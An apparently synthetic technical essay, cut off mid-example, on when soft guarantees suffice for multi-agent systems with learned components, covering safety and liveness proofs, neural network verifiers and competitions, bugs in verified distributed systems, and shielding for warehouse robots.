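# Formal guarantees and learned components in multi-agent systems: when soft guarantees are enough

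## What must a multi-agent system guarantee, and what is a soft guarantee?

A multi-agent system consists of several programs or robots that each make their own decisions and affect one another. Examples include a fleet of warehouse robots and a set of trading programs that bid against each other for electricity. Engineers of such systems often want formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Many also want learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Learned components can cope with surroundings for which nobody could write out all the rules, but they seldom come with a proof.

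In July 2018, a group of five researchers discussed this conflict at the sixth International Workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS) in Stockholm. Mascardi, Weyns and colleagues (2019) published the outcome in *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*. The group held that engineers of multi-agent systems often require formally verifiable guarantees, which deep learning models typically do not allow yet. The resulting challenge is to determine when engineers can relax such guarantees and accept "soft" ones instead, and whether, and how, they can apply machine learning without weakening the guarantees at all.

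The group put the word "soft" in quotation marks and did not define it. A soft guarantee could be anything from a proven bound on the probability of failure down to a good score on a test, and whether a warehouse or a hospital should accept one depends a good deal on which kind it is.

### Agents, and why several are harder than one

Developers in this field have traditionally written agents by hand. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes the predominant approach, in which an agent has goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and plans that a developer has usually written in advance. An interpreter repeatedly updates the beliefs from sensors and messages, selects a plan whose trigger and conditions fit the situation, and carries out one step of it. For example, a delivery robot that believes there is a pallet in the aisle would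 select a plan for going around it.

Bordini and colleagues claim that such programs are easier to understand and verify than learned ones. They work on these languages themselves, but the claim is plausible because people can read every plan. They also envisage hybrids in which agents learn some behaviours while developers program others, perhaps the supervisory ones.

Even hand-written agents are difficult to check once there are several of them. Lamport (1977) explained in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that concurrent processes can interleave their steps in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in about 5.5 trillion. A tester sees only a handful of these orders, and the fault may be in one that rarely occurs.

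Agents pose a further difficulty because developers choose them for their ability to adapt to situations nobody listed beforehand, and a system that adapts will sometimes behave in ways its owners didn't expect. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, named the lack of assurance as one of two issues that hinder the adoption of agent technology.

### A warehouse with fifty robots

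Take a warehouse in which 50 robots carry orders from the shelves to the packing stations. The aisles meet at junctions with room for one robot. Together the robots make 50,000 junction crossings a day, so each robot makes about one every minute and a half. The owner has four requirements:

- R1: two robots are never in one junction at the same time.
- R2: the robots eventually deliver every accepted order.
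- R3: the mean delivery time is under ten minutes.
- R4: a robot reserves a junction before it enters.

Each junction has a controller, a hand-written program that grants the reservation to one robot at a time. The warehouse also has two learned components, a camera network that reports whether a junction is occupied and a policy that chooses each robot's route. When the camera network's report changes to "empty", the controller frees the junction for the next robot.

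*Engineering Reliable Multiagent Systems* (2019), the record of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, suggests a way to find the requirements for systems that replace people in regulated work. Designers can look at how society licenses humans for the job, including the skills it tests, the abilities it takes for granted and the laws that apply. For the warehouse, the rules for forklift drivers would be a natural start. They would yield something like R1 and R4, while R3 comes from the sales department.

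Another working group at the same seminar asked what it means for several agents to be "collectively reliable" but did not answer the question. The list above shows why it is difficult. An engineer can check R4 by looking at each robot separately, but R1 concerns two robots at once and can fail even when every robot follows its own rules.

### Safety and liveness

R1 and R2 need different kinds of proof, and an observer would notice their violations in different ways. Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for this distinction. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

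Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both exact. They treat one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs, namely the acceptable ones. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong beyond repair at some identifiable point:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σ[i]β ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σ[i] stands for the first i states of the run σ. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

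for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

By these definitions, R1 and R4 are safety properties. A recording of two robots in one junction proves a violation, whatever happens next. R2 is a liveness property, and no recording can prove that it was violated, because an order that has been on its way for three days may still arrive tomorrow.

This makes R2 an odd promise to make to a customer. Winikoff pointed out that "eventually" can be too weak, because people usually mean "reasonably soon", and also too strong, because delivery may be impossible, as in his example of a logistics system in which a key bridge is out of use. The owner of the warehouse could fix both problems by writing "within an hour, unless the shelf is out of reach". The deadline turns R2 into a safety property, since after an hour the recording shows whether the system met it. The proof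 usually becomes harder, because it must also account for time.

Whether R3 is a safety or a liveness property depends on what the mean is taken over. If it is the mean over each day's deliveries, R3 is a safety property, because the recording is enough to tell at midnight whether the robots missed the target. If it is a long-run average, R3 is a liveness property in the formal sense, because no finite stretch of days can settle it. If it is an expected value over all the days that might have occurred, R3 is neither, because it is not a property of a single run.

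Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an engineer can in principle split any requirement on single runs into these two parts and prove them separately. To prove the safety part, the engineer shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of junctions between a parcel and its packing station. If the learned route policy may send a robot on one detour after another, this number need not fall, and the proof of R2 fails. The proof of R1 is unaffected because R1 does not depend on the routes.

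### Checking R1 by hand

Model checking is a method of formal verification that automatically searches all of a model's possible behaviours. For two robots and one junction, the search is small enough to do on paper.

A simplified model of the warehouse includes only the status of each robot and of the junction's reservation. Each robot is away, cleared to enter, or inside the junction. The reservation is free, held by robot 1, or held by robot 2. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conceivable states. The state can change in three ways. A robot that is away can reserve the junction if the reservation is free, and is then cleared to enter. A cleared robot can enter. A robot inside can leave, and the controller then frees the reservation immediately.

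At the start, both robots are away and the reservation is free, so only two steps are possible: robot 1 reserves, or robot 2 does. If robot 1 reserves, robot 2 has no step available because the reservation is taken. The only possible next steps are for robot 1 to enter and then leave, which brings back the starting state. The same holds with the roles swapped if robot 2 reserves first. The search therefore finds five reachable states: the start, robot 1 cleared, robot 1 inside, robot 2 cleared, and robot 2 inside. Of the 27 conceivable states, three have both robots inside, and none of these is reachable, so R1 holds in every behaviour of this model. R4 also holds, because a robot can enter the junction only after reserving it.

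A model checker does the same by machine and on a larger scale, but it too can only handle systems up to a certain size. Fifty robots with only ten possible positions each have up to 10⁵⁰ joint positions. Mascardi and colleagues reported that the tools available in 2018 for model checking agent programs could not handle larger programs. They also described a workshop paper by Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher on one remedy, removing the parts of the program that cannot affect the property being checked before the search begins. *Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy*, written by the organisers of a 2020 workshop, still listed scalability and learned components among the open problems of verification.

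A proof can sometimes avoid the search by using an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step of any process can make false. Lamport proved his examples this way. For the junction, one such invariant is that whenever a robot is cleared or inside, the reservation is in its name. This is true at the start because no robot is cleared or inside. A robot can reserve only when the reservation is free, and the condition implies that no other robot is cleared or inside then. Entering doesn't change the reservation. Leaving frees it, but the robot that left is no longer cleared or inside. The condition therefore stays true after every step, and since the reservation carries one name at a time, two robots are never inside together. The argument doesn't depend on the number of robots, so it also holds for 50. However, a person or a tool has to find the invariant.

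The same small model does not satisfy its share of R2, because robot 1 could keep reserving, entering and leaving the junction forever while robot 2 waits with its parcel. Lamport noticed that his own programs had a similar problem. Runs in which the same process always moves have to be ruled out, though only to prove liveness. Ruling them out is not enough for the junction, because robot 2 might get its turn only when robot 1 holds the reservation. A queue at the junction would solve this.

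So far the model contains no learned component, because the controller knows at once when a robot has left. In the warehouse, the controller has to rely on the cameras. We therefore add a step in which the camera network may wrongly report "empty" while a robot is inside, and the controller then frees the reservation. Two robots can now be in the junction after five steps: robot 1 reserves, robot 1 enters, the network wrongly reports "empty", robot 2 reserves, and robot 2 enters. Both robots reserved before entering, so R4 holds throughout.

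A false "occupied" report is much less serious than a false "empty" one. The controller keeps an empty junction closed, which delays robots and may eventually violate R2 and R3, but does not endanger R1. A guarantee about the cameras should therefore cover false "empty" reports separately. Letting robots enter without reservations whenever the cameras report "empty" would not help, because two robots can receive a correct "empty" report at the same instant and both drive in.

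### From proofs to test scores

Write B(M) for the set of all behaviours of a model M. Alpern and Schneider define a property P as holding for a program when the program's behaviours all lie within P, which gives the strongest kind of guarantee, truth in all behaviours:

B(M) ⊆ P.

The hand check established this for R1 in the model with five states. It did not establish whether the warehouse behaves like M, or whether P is what the owner wanted. For example, two robots in one junction are a violation in the model, but a robot and a forklift are not, because the model does not include forklifts.

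With the cameras in the model, R1 is true only under an assumption. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the camera network never reports an occupied junction as empty. The guarantee is then

B(M) ∩ A ⊆ P.

The proof doesn't establish how often A holds. It also doesn't cover behaviours outside A, so even one false report a year takes the warehouse outside the proof's scope. Both of these are hard guarantees, meaning proofs that a property holds in every behaviour the stated assumptions allow. A soft guarantee is a weaker claim that the property holds with a stated probability or confidence, on average, or to a stated degree.

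The soft guarantee nearest to a proof is a probability of at least p in a known model:

Pr_M(P) ≥ p.

Here M contains probabilities as well as possible steps. The bound may be a theorem, but it does not establish that the probabilities in M match the real ones. According to the Schloss Dagstuhl record, planners of telecommunication networks have simulators that they trust as models of reality, while autonomous driving has no such established model. It also matters whether p refers to a single crossing or to a longer period. If a crossing violates R1 with a probability of one in a million, R1 holds with probability 99.9999 per cent per crossing, but at 50,000 crossings a day the owner should expect a violation about every 20 days, or some 18 a year.

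Often nobody knows the chances, and engineers estimate them from samples. The guarantee then takes the form "error at most e with confidence 1−d". If h is the camera network, and err(h) is the probability that it misreports a new scene from the same source as the samples, the claim is

Pr(err(h) ≤ e) ≥ 1 − d,

where the outer probability refers to the luck of the draw. The two numbers are easy to confuse. With e = 0.001 and d = 0.05, the network misreports at most one scene in a thousand, unless the engineers were unlucky with their samples, which happens at most once in twenty such exercises. How many samples this takes is a matter of its own, and for rare errors the number is large. The formula leaves open whether tomorrow's scenes come from the same source. New lamps in the hall, or robots in a new colour, and the claim is about a warehouse that no longer exists.

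R3 is a limit on an average. With T for the delivery time of an order, it requires

E[T] < 10 minutes.

R3 can hold even if some orders take very long. If 99 orders take five minutes each and the hundredth takes eight hours, the mean is 9.75 minutes and R3 holds. R3 does keep the share of orders that take an hour or longer below one in six, because delivery times can't be negative and a sixth of the orders at an hour each would already bring the mean to ten minutes. But if the owner computes the mean over delivered orders only, an order that never arrives is not counted.

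At the bottom there is the test score. If the camera network is right on k of n test scenes, its score is

s = k / n.

A bare score is a measurement of n past cases. A score of 0.999 on 10,000 scenes means ten errors, but it doesn't show how many of them were false "empty" reports. It supports a conclusion about the next scene only if the engineers drew the test scenes at random from the conditions of use and did not tune the network to them. In that case, they can turn the score into a claim with an e and a d. Many published figures about learned components are bare scores, and calling them guarantees, even soft ones, overstates what they show.

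In practice the kinds mix. The proof of R1 under assumption A means that R1 can fail only in behaviours in which A fails too. Hence

Pr(R1 fails) ≤ Pr(A fails),

provided both sides refer to the same stretch of time. A hard proof about the junctions and a sampled error rate for the cameras together make a soft guarantee of R1. The result is no better than the sample, which does not make the proof idle: without it, a low error rate for the cameras would tell the owner nothing definite about collisions.

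### Proofs have conditions too

A system with a hard guarantee can still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. None of them contains a learned component, and all three have machine-checked proofs about the running code, not just a model of it. The study found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it, and deliberately disrupting the network and disks.

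| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the thin code between the proved program and the network, disks and operating system) | 11 | Chapar applied a duplicated network packet a second time, so that an old value could overwrite a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out executing the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |
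| Protocols (the proved core) | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Most came from assumptions that nobody had checked. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its developers ran it over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

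The specification bugs are in one way more disturbing, because they concern what was actually proved. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They understood the consistency property not to include executing each request exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. Even so, two groups of experts had read the same formal statement and expected different things from it. The build tool, meanwhile, would have passed any program after the prover crashed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

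Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol mistakes, which are notoriously hard to avoid, but found none. That zero, in the last row, is as important as the sixteen bugs they did find. In a sample of 555 bug reports about four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger products with many more features, and three prototypes are a small basis for any generalisation. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a verified component can violate a verified property only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools that happens to hide the first, whereas a single mistake is enough in the shim layer.

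The warehouse also has a shim layer. Even if the cameras never err and the controller is correct, the radio link between them might deliver a message twice. A second copy of an old "empty" report, correct when it was sent, could arrive while the next robot is inside. The controller would then free the junction, and another robot would drive in. The proof of R1 would still be valid for the model, in which messages do not repeat. The hand check is also further from a running system than the proofs of IronFleet or Verdi, because the controller's code has not been written yet. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis argues that verifying the design of Raft, the protocol Verdi implements, does not guarantee that programs written from it are correct. Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in saying so, but the shim-layer bugs support the claim.

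Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers should test the assumptions of a proof, and built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Such testing is feasible because most of the assumptions in their systems were easy to state once someone had thought of them, such as that packets may repeat or that a write to disk may stop halfway. The assumption that the cameras never report an occupied junction as empty is just as easy to state, but to test it an engineer would need to know which of countless possible scenes the network gets wrong. Reading the network's code does not help, because its behaviour is determined by numbers set during training.

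## Can a learned component itself be proved correct?

A trained network's parameters define an exact mathematical function, so it is possible to prove things about the network even though nobody can read it the way a developer reads a plan. Most research on such proofs concerns networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

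To verify a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input from the set whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier proves that none exists, the condition holds for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried.

### A network with two neurons

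The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons and one input, x, between −1 and 1. It computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. A verifier can prove this bound in several ways.

An exact encoding turns each neuron into linear inequalities with a switch. For a neuron whose sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 and whose output is a, they are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ = 0 or 1.

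Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can search such a system for an x with y > 1. With two neurons, the switches have four possible settings. If only the first neuron is on, y = x, and if only the second is on, y = −x. If both are on or both are off, x and y must both be 0. No setting allows y > 1, which completes the proof. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides formulas that mix logic with arithmetic, would treat the same cases as "either-or" statements.

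The number of settings doubles with every neuron, so verifiers try to avoid listing them. Bound propagation starts from the input's range and computes a range for each neuron in turn. In the example, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1, because the calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same x, or for one reaching 1 only where the other is 0.

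Branch and bound recovers this information by splitting the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron's output is 0, so the bound falls to 1. The bound also falls to 1 for x between −1 and 0. In a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open pieces, removes each piece whose bound is good enough, and splits the others, either at an input value or at the point where a neuron switches on. It stops early if it finds a counterexample.

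Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Current verifiers often enclose a neuron between sloping lines instead of constants. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without any split. Some functions still need a split. On the same range, w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) has a true maximum of ½, but constant bounds give 1 and the best straight lines give ¾. After one split at zero, the lines give ½.

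### Hard in theory, faster in practice

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one, or of ruling one out, takes exponentially long in the worst case. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems made by converting random formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks with one hidden layer. One output reaches 1 only if the input satisfies the formula, and the other detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, and most computer scientists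 do not expect one to exist.

Verification is usually easier than the worst case, however. Katz and colleagues studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks take the course and speed of the aircraft and of an intruder, and advise the aircraft to turn or to carry on. One network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible switch settings to list. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

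Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one by one, and only occasionally has to split a ReLU into its two cases. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. These are hard guarantees about learned components, and they cover continuous ranges of flight situations.

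The contest still uses the same networks. It tests four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ran from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three of the 13 competing verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the prototype networks do not have all the properties their developers specified. A counterexample is nearly as useful to an engineer as a proof, because it is a concrete situation to retrain on or guard against.

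### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The winner of the contest, α,β-CROWN, combines line-based bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adds MILP for smaller networks. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. SuperSimple, which its developer deliberately kept basic, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits. It solved 1,551 problems. The table lists some of α,β-CROWN's results.

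| Networks | Parameters per network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | Ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each colour value by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
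| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a photograph | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The safety certificates are a learned version of the invariants used for the junction. A network assigns a value to each state of a controlled machine, and the verifier must show that these values mark only safe states and that no step leads out of the marked region. The network being verified includes the machine's dynamics and its controller. Such a proof covers the whole bounded state space, but the machines have only two to six state variables.

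The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the last row shows. The number of neurons that can switch between on and off within the set of inputs matters more, since a neuron that stays on or off throughout needs no split. For one set of problems in the contest, the designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can switch, which makes it harder to verify. The transformers are small but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

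Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but at present this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues include CIFAR-10 networks trained for easier verification. One of them classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN could also prove, within 1,000 seconds per image, that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 would not alter the answer. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, gets 57.2 per cent right, with proofs for 35.5 per cent at that range. A camera network that misjudged two scenes in five would be of no use at a junction, even with proofs for some of its answers.

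A network can score well on a test set and still fail when its input changes slightly. In traffic-sign recognition, two of the three networks score above 95 per cent on German road signs, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 robustness problems, and no verifier proved any of the 45. The problems use only three images per network, with five sizes of change for each, so the ratio is weak evidence about road signs in general.

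Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such error and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Most of the 955 recorded for a new tool, Agate, seem to come from a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of that set had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so there is hardly any chance of catching a false proof there. ACT also made ten errors elsewhere, so I would not count its 200 proofs as established.

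Some of the answers are not meant as hard guarantees. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can fall back on a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees, and the developer of SobolBox describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Rounding is another weak point, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would help with faults like the one in IronFleet's build tool.

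### Several agents and many steps

In the warehouse, a network's output changes what the network sees next. A wrong "empty" report lets a second robot in, so the next image contains two robots. To prove a property of the whole system, a verifier has to follow this loop over time for all the agents at once.

*Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) summarises work by Kouvaros, Akintunde, Botoeva and Lomuscio on agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose their actions by symbolic rules, as the cameras and the junction controller do together. The group proved that even plain reachability, the question of whether such a system can ever get into a given state, is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. An algorithm can always find the answer for a single ReLU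 network, though it may take far too long.

The group therefore limited the number of steps. For k steps, a verifier can write out k copies of each network, feed the results of each step into the next, and pass the combined problem to a MILP solver. This method can check properties written in a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, a language for stating what some agents can bring about whatever the others do, such as "robots 1 and 2 can clear the junction within five steps, whatever robot 3 does". *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes the tool as a custom one built on Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

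The bounded problem is decidable, but the group could place it only in a complexity class called coNEXPTIME, in which a counterexample may be exponentially large. In the warehouse, if each robot's route policy had 300 ReLUs, like an ACAS Xu network, checking ten steps would need up to 6,000 switches for two robots and up to 150,000 for 50. According to Kouvaros, the group also divided the encoding by execution path so that computers can search the paths in parallel, and this often revealed bugs after only a few steps. However, finding no bug within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1.

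Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, went beyond the fixed limit. Their agents may have memory, so an action can depend on everything an agent has observed so far, and the environment may respond in any of several ways. They wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic, which can express both R1 ("always") and R2 ("eventually"). They showed that the bounded problem is decidable and the unbounded one is not, and then offered three procedures that work in some cases:

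- Unrolling writes out the steps up to a limit, as in the earlier work.
- Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat forever. A lasso on which an order never arrives would refute R2, even though no finite recording can.
- Invariant synthesis searches automatically for an invariant like the one for the junction, which would prove R1 for all time.

The method solves the resulting constraints with bound propagation through time where that is precise enough, and with an exact MILP encoding otherwise. In tests on standard single-agent and multi-agent learning environments, it was faster than earlier methods on every bounded problem compared, by up to a factor of ten. The paper also reports the first verification of unbounded requirements for such systems.

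Bounds tend to get looser with each step, and having several agents makes this worse. Suppose two robots drive one behind the other and receive the same speed command, anywhere between 0 and 1 metre per second. The distance between them never changes. A verifier that keeps a separate range for each position loses track of the fact that the speeds are equal, so it has to allow for the rear robot driving at full speed while the front one stands still. After ten seconds its bound on the gap is ten metres too loose, and it reports a possible collision that cannot happen. Keeping track of the shared speed requires tighter bounds, splits or an exact encoding, all of which take time.

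Other researchers model the environment as probabilistic. In a neuro-symbolic stochastic game, agents with neural perception pursue their own goals while chance affects what happens next. The goal is to find a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) presents optimal strategies for an aircraft collision-avoidance example, VCAS[2], over two short time horizons that start from time values of 3 and 4. Both horizons are far shorter than a working day in the warehouse.

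If hand-written agents all follow the same template, a property can often be proved for any number of them by checking every system up to a certain size, called the cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used cutoffs to verify foraging and aggregation algorithms for robot swarms of any size. Extending this method to agents with neural components was still future work in 2023.

### "Occupied" has no definition in pixels

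Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove assumption A, that the camera network never reports an occupied junction as empty. The statement to prove would be

for every image v in O, h(v) ≠ "empty",

where h is the network and O is the set of all images that show an occupied junction. Nobody can write down O. If there were a formula that picked out the images with a robot in them, the warehouse would use the formula and not need the network.

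ACAS Xu does not have this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. "The intruder is at least so many metres away" describes a range of input values, and an engineer can discuss with a pilot whether that range is right. The warehouse's route policy similarly takes positions and destinations as inputs, so the owner could ask for a proof that it never sends a robot into a closed aisle. The camera network does have the problem, because it receives only brightness values.

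Most proofs about image networks therefore replace O with the neighbourhood of a photograph that a person has labelled. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each value by at most one brightness level gives more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, and a proof covers all of them, which no test could do. But these images all look the same to a person, and they are a tiny share of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. An image of a robot in a new colour, or of the same robot half a metre further on, is outside the neighbourhood.

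The indoor-recognition problems in the contest come closer to what the warehouse needs, because they vary the camera's position. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements covered, but a passing forklift would probably shake the junction camera by more than that.

A different substitute is a second network that generates images. In another set of problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The network being verified then estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can treat the two as one network with five inputs and prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The property is now stated in metres, which is an improvement. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12. However, the proof covers only images that the generator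 can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a robot under a flickering lamp, the proof doesn't cover that case. Whether the generated images resemble real ones must again be checked by sampling.

### A proof needs a model of the world

A definition of "occupied" would still not specify how the robots, the floor and the radio link behave. For the loop that Hosseini and colleagues verified, someone has to supply a rule that gives the possible next states after each action, and the rule must be piecewise linear or approximated by linear pieces. In one set of contest problems, a neural network controls a small drone, and a second network, trained to imitate the equations of flight, models the drone. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the set's 80 stability properties, and each proof applies to the drone as the second network models it.

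Researchers disagree about how much such models can do for AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. This is again B(M) ⊆ P, or a bound on the probability of P, except that M now has to include whatever part of the world the system can affect.

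Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a proof is about the symbols in the model, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He argued that for the dangers that worry people most, nobody has detailed enough models or could measure the starting conditions they require. He did not expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles in time.

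I think Dickson is right about such dangers, but the objection is weaker for the warehouse, because a proof doesn't always need an accurate forecast. If no robot can drive faster than two metres per second, a robot three metres from the junction cannot be in it one second from now. The model behind this argument only has to be right about the robot's top speed, which an engineer can limit in the motor and check with a stopwatch. Dalrymple and colleagues can rely on cautious models like this wherever somebody can find them, which seems feasible for R1. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a newly designed molecule might do in a human body, so a system that could design such molecules is a much harder case. The answer therefore depends on whether a given danger has a simple bound that people can test, which has to be settled case by case.

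Where no such bound is available, agents might learn the model themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) outlines a research programme for this but reports no experiments. Its example is a warehouse delivery robot that would learn to predict its surroundings while building a simplified model that a model checker can search. The robot would change its policy only if the new policy was better in every model that fits the data so far. When it met something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would propose a revised specification and a small program describing the new situation, and the verifier would return counterexamples until the two agreed.

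Delgrange also describes how the scheme could fail. A robot that has trained mainly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because no forklift has ever appeared there in the data. The proof succeeds, but the robot then encounters a forklift in the shortcut. To prevent this, the verifier would have to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had seen enough of it, which requires an estimate of the model's error in places the robot seldom visits. Existing estimates often assume that the data keep coming from the same source or that the robot has already explored everything. With a learned model, even a flawless proof would therefore give the owner only a soft guarantee, whose strength would depend on how much the robot had seen.

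## Can a learned component be used without weakening the guarantee?

The 2018 group also asked whether engineers can use machine learning without weakening a guarantee. They can, if the proof holds for every output of the learned component. The hand check of R1 was such a proof. It doesn't depend on when or why a robot tries to cross, so two robots would never be inside the junction together, even if the route policy were a neural network or a random number generator.

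Write M(C) for the system with the learned component C in it. The guarantee is then

B(M(C)) ⊆ P for every possible C.

To prove this, an engineer models C as able to return any output each time it makes a choice. Nobody then has to verify the network, and its developers can retrain it without invalidating the proof. However, some outputs may lead to a violation. A conventional component has to block those, and it needs some information about the environment to detect them in time.

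### A shield for two robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a component, which they call a shield, from the specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. They treat the problem as a game in which the system chooses actions and the surroundings respond in any way the model allows. The system wins if it never visits an unsafe state.

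In the earlier model of the junction, a robot could stop at will. Real robots roll on for a moment. Suppose there are no reservations, and the route policy simply tells each robot to go or to wait. Each robot is in one of three positions:

- Waiting: it stays there on "wait" and becomes committed on "go".
- Committed: it is too close to stop, and will be inside one step later whatever the command.
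- Inside: it may leave at the next step or take longer, and nobody can predict which. Once it has left, it counts as waiting for its next crossing.

Two robots have nine joint states, of which one, both inside, is unsafe. The computation starts with the set W₀ of the other eight and repeatedly applies the rule

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : some action keeps the system in Wᵢ, however the surroundings respond}

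until nothing changes.

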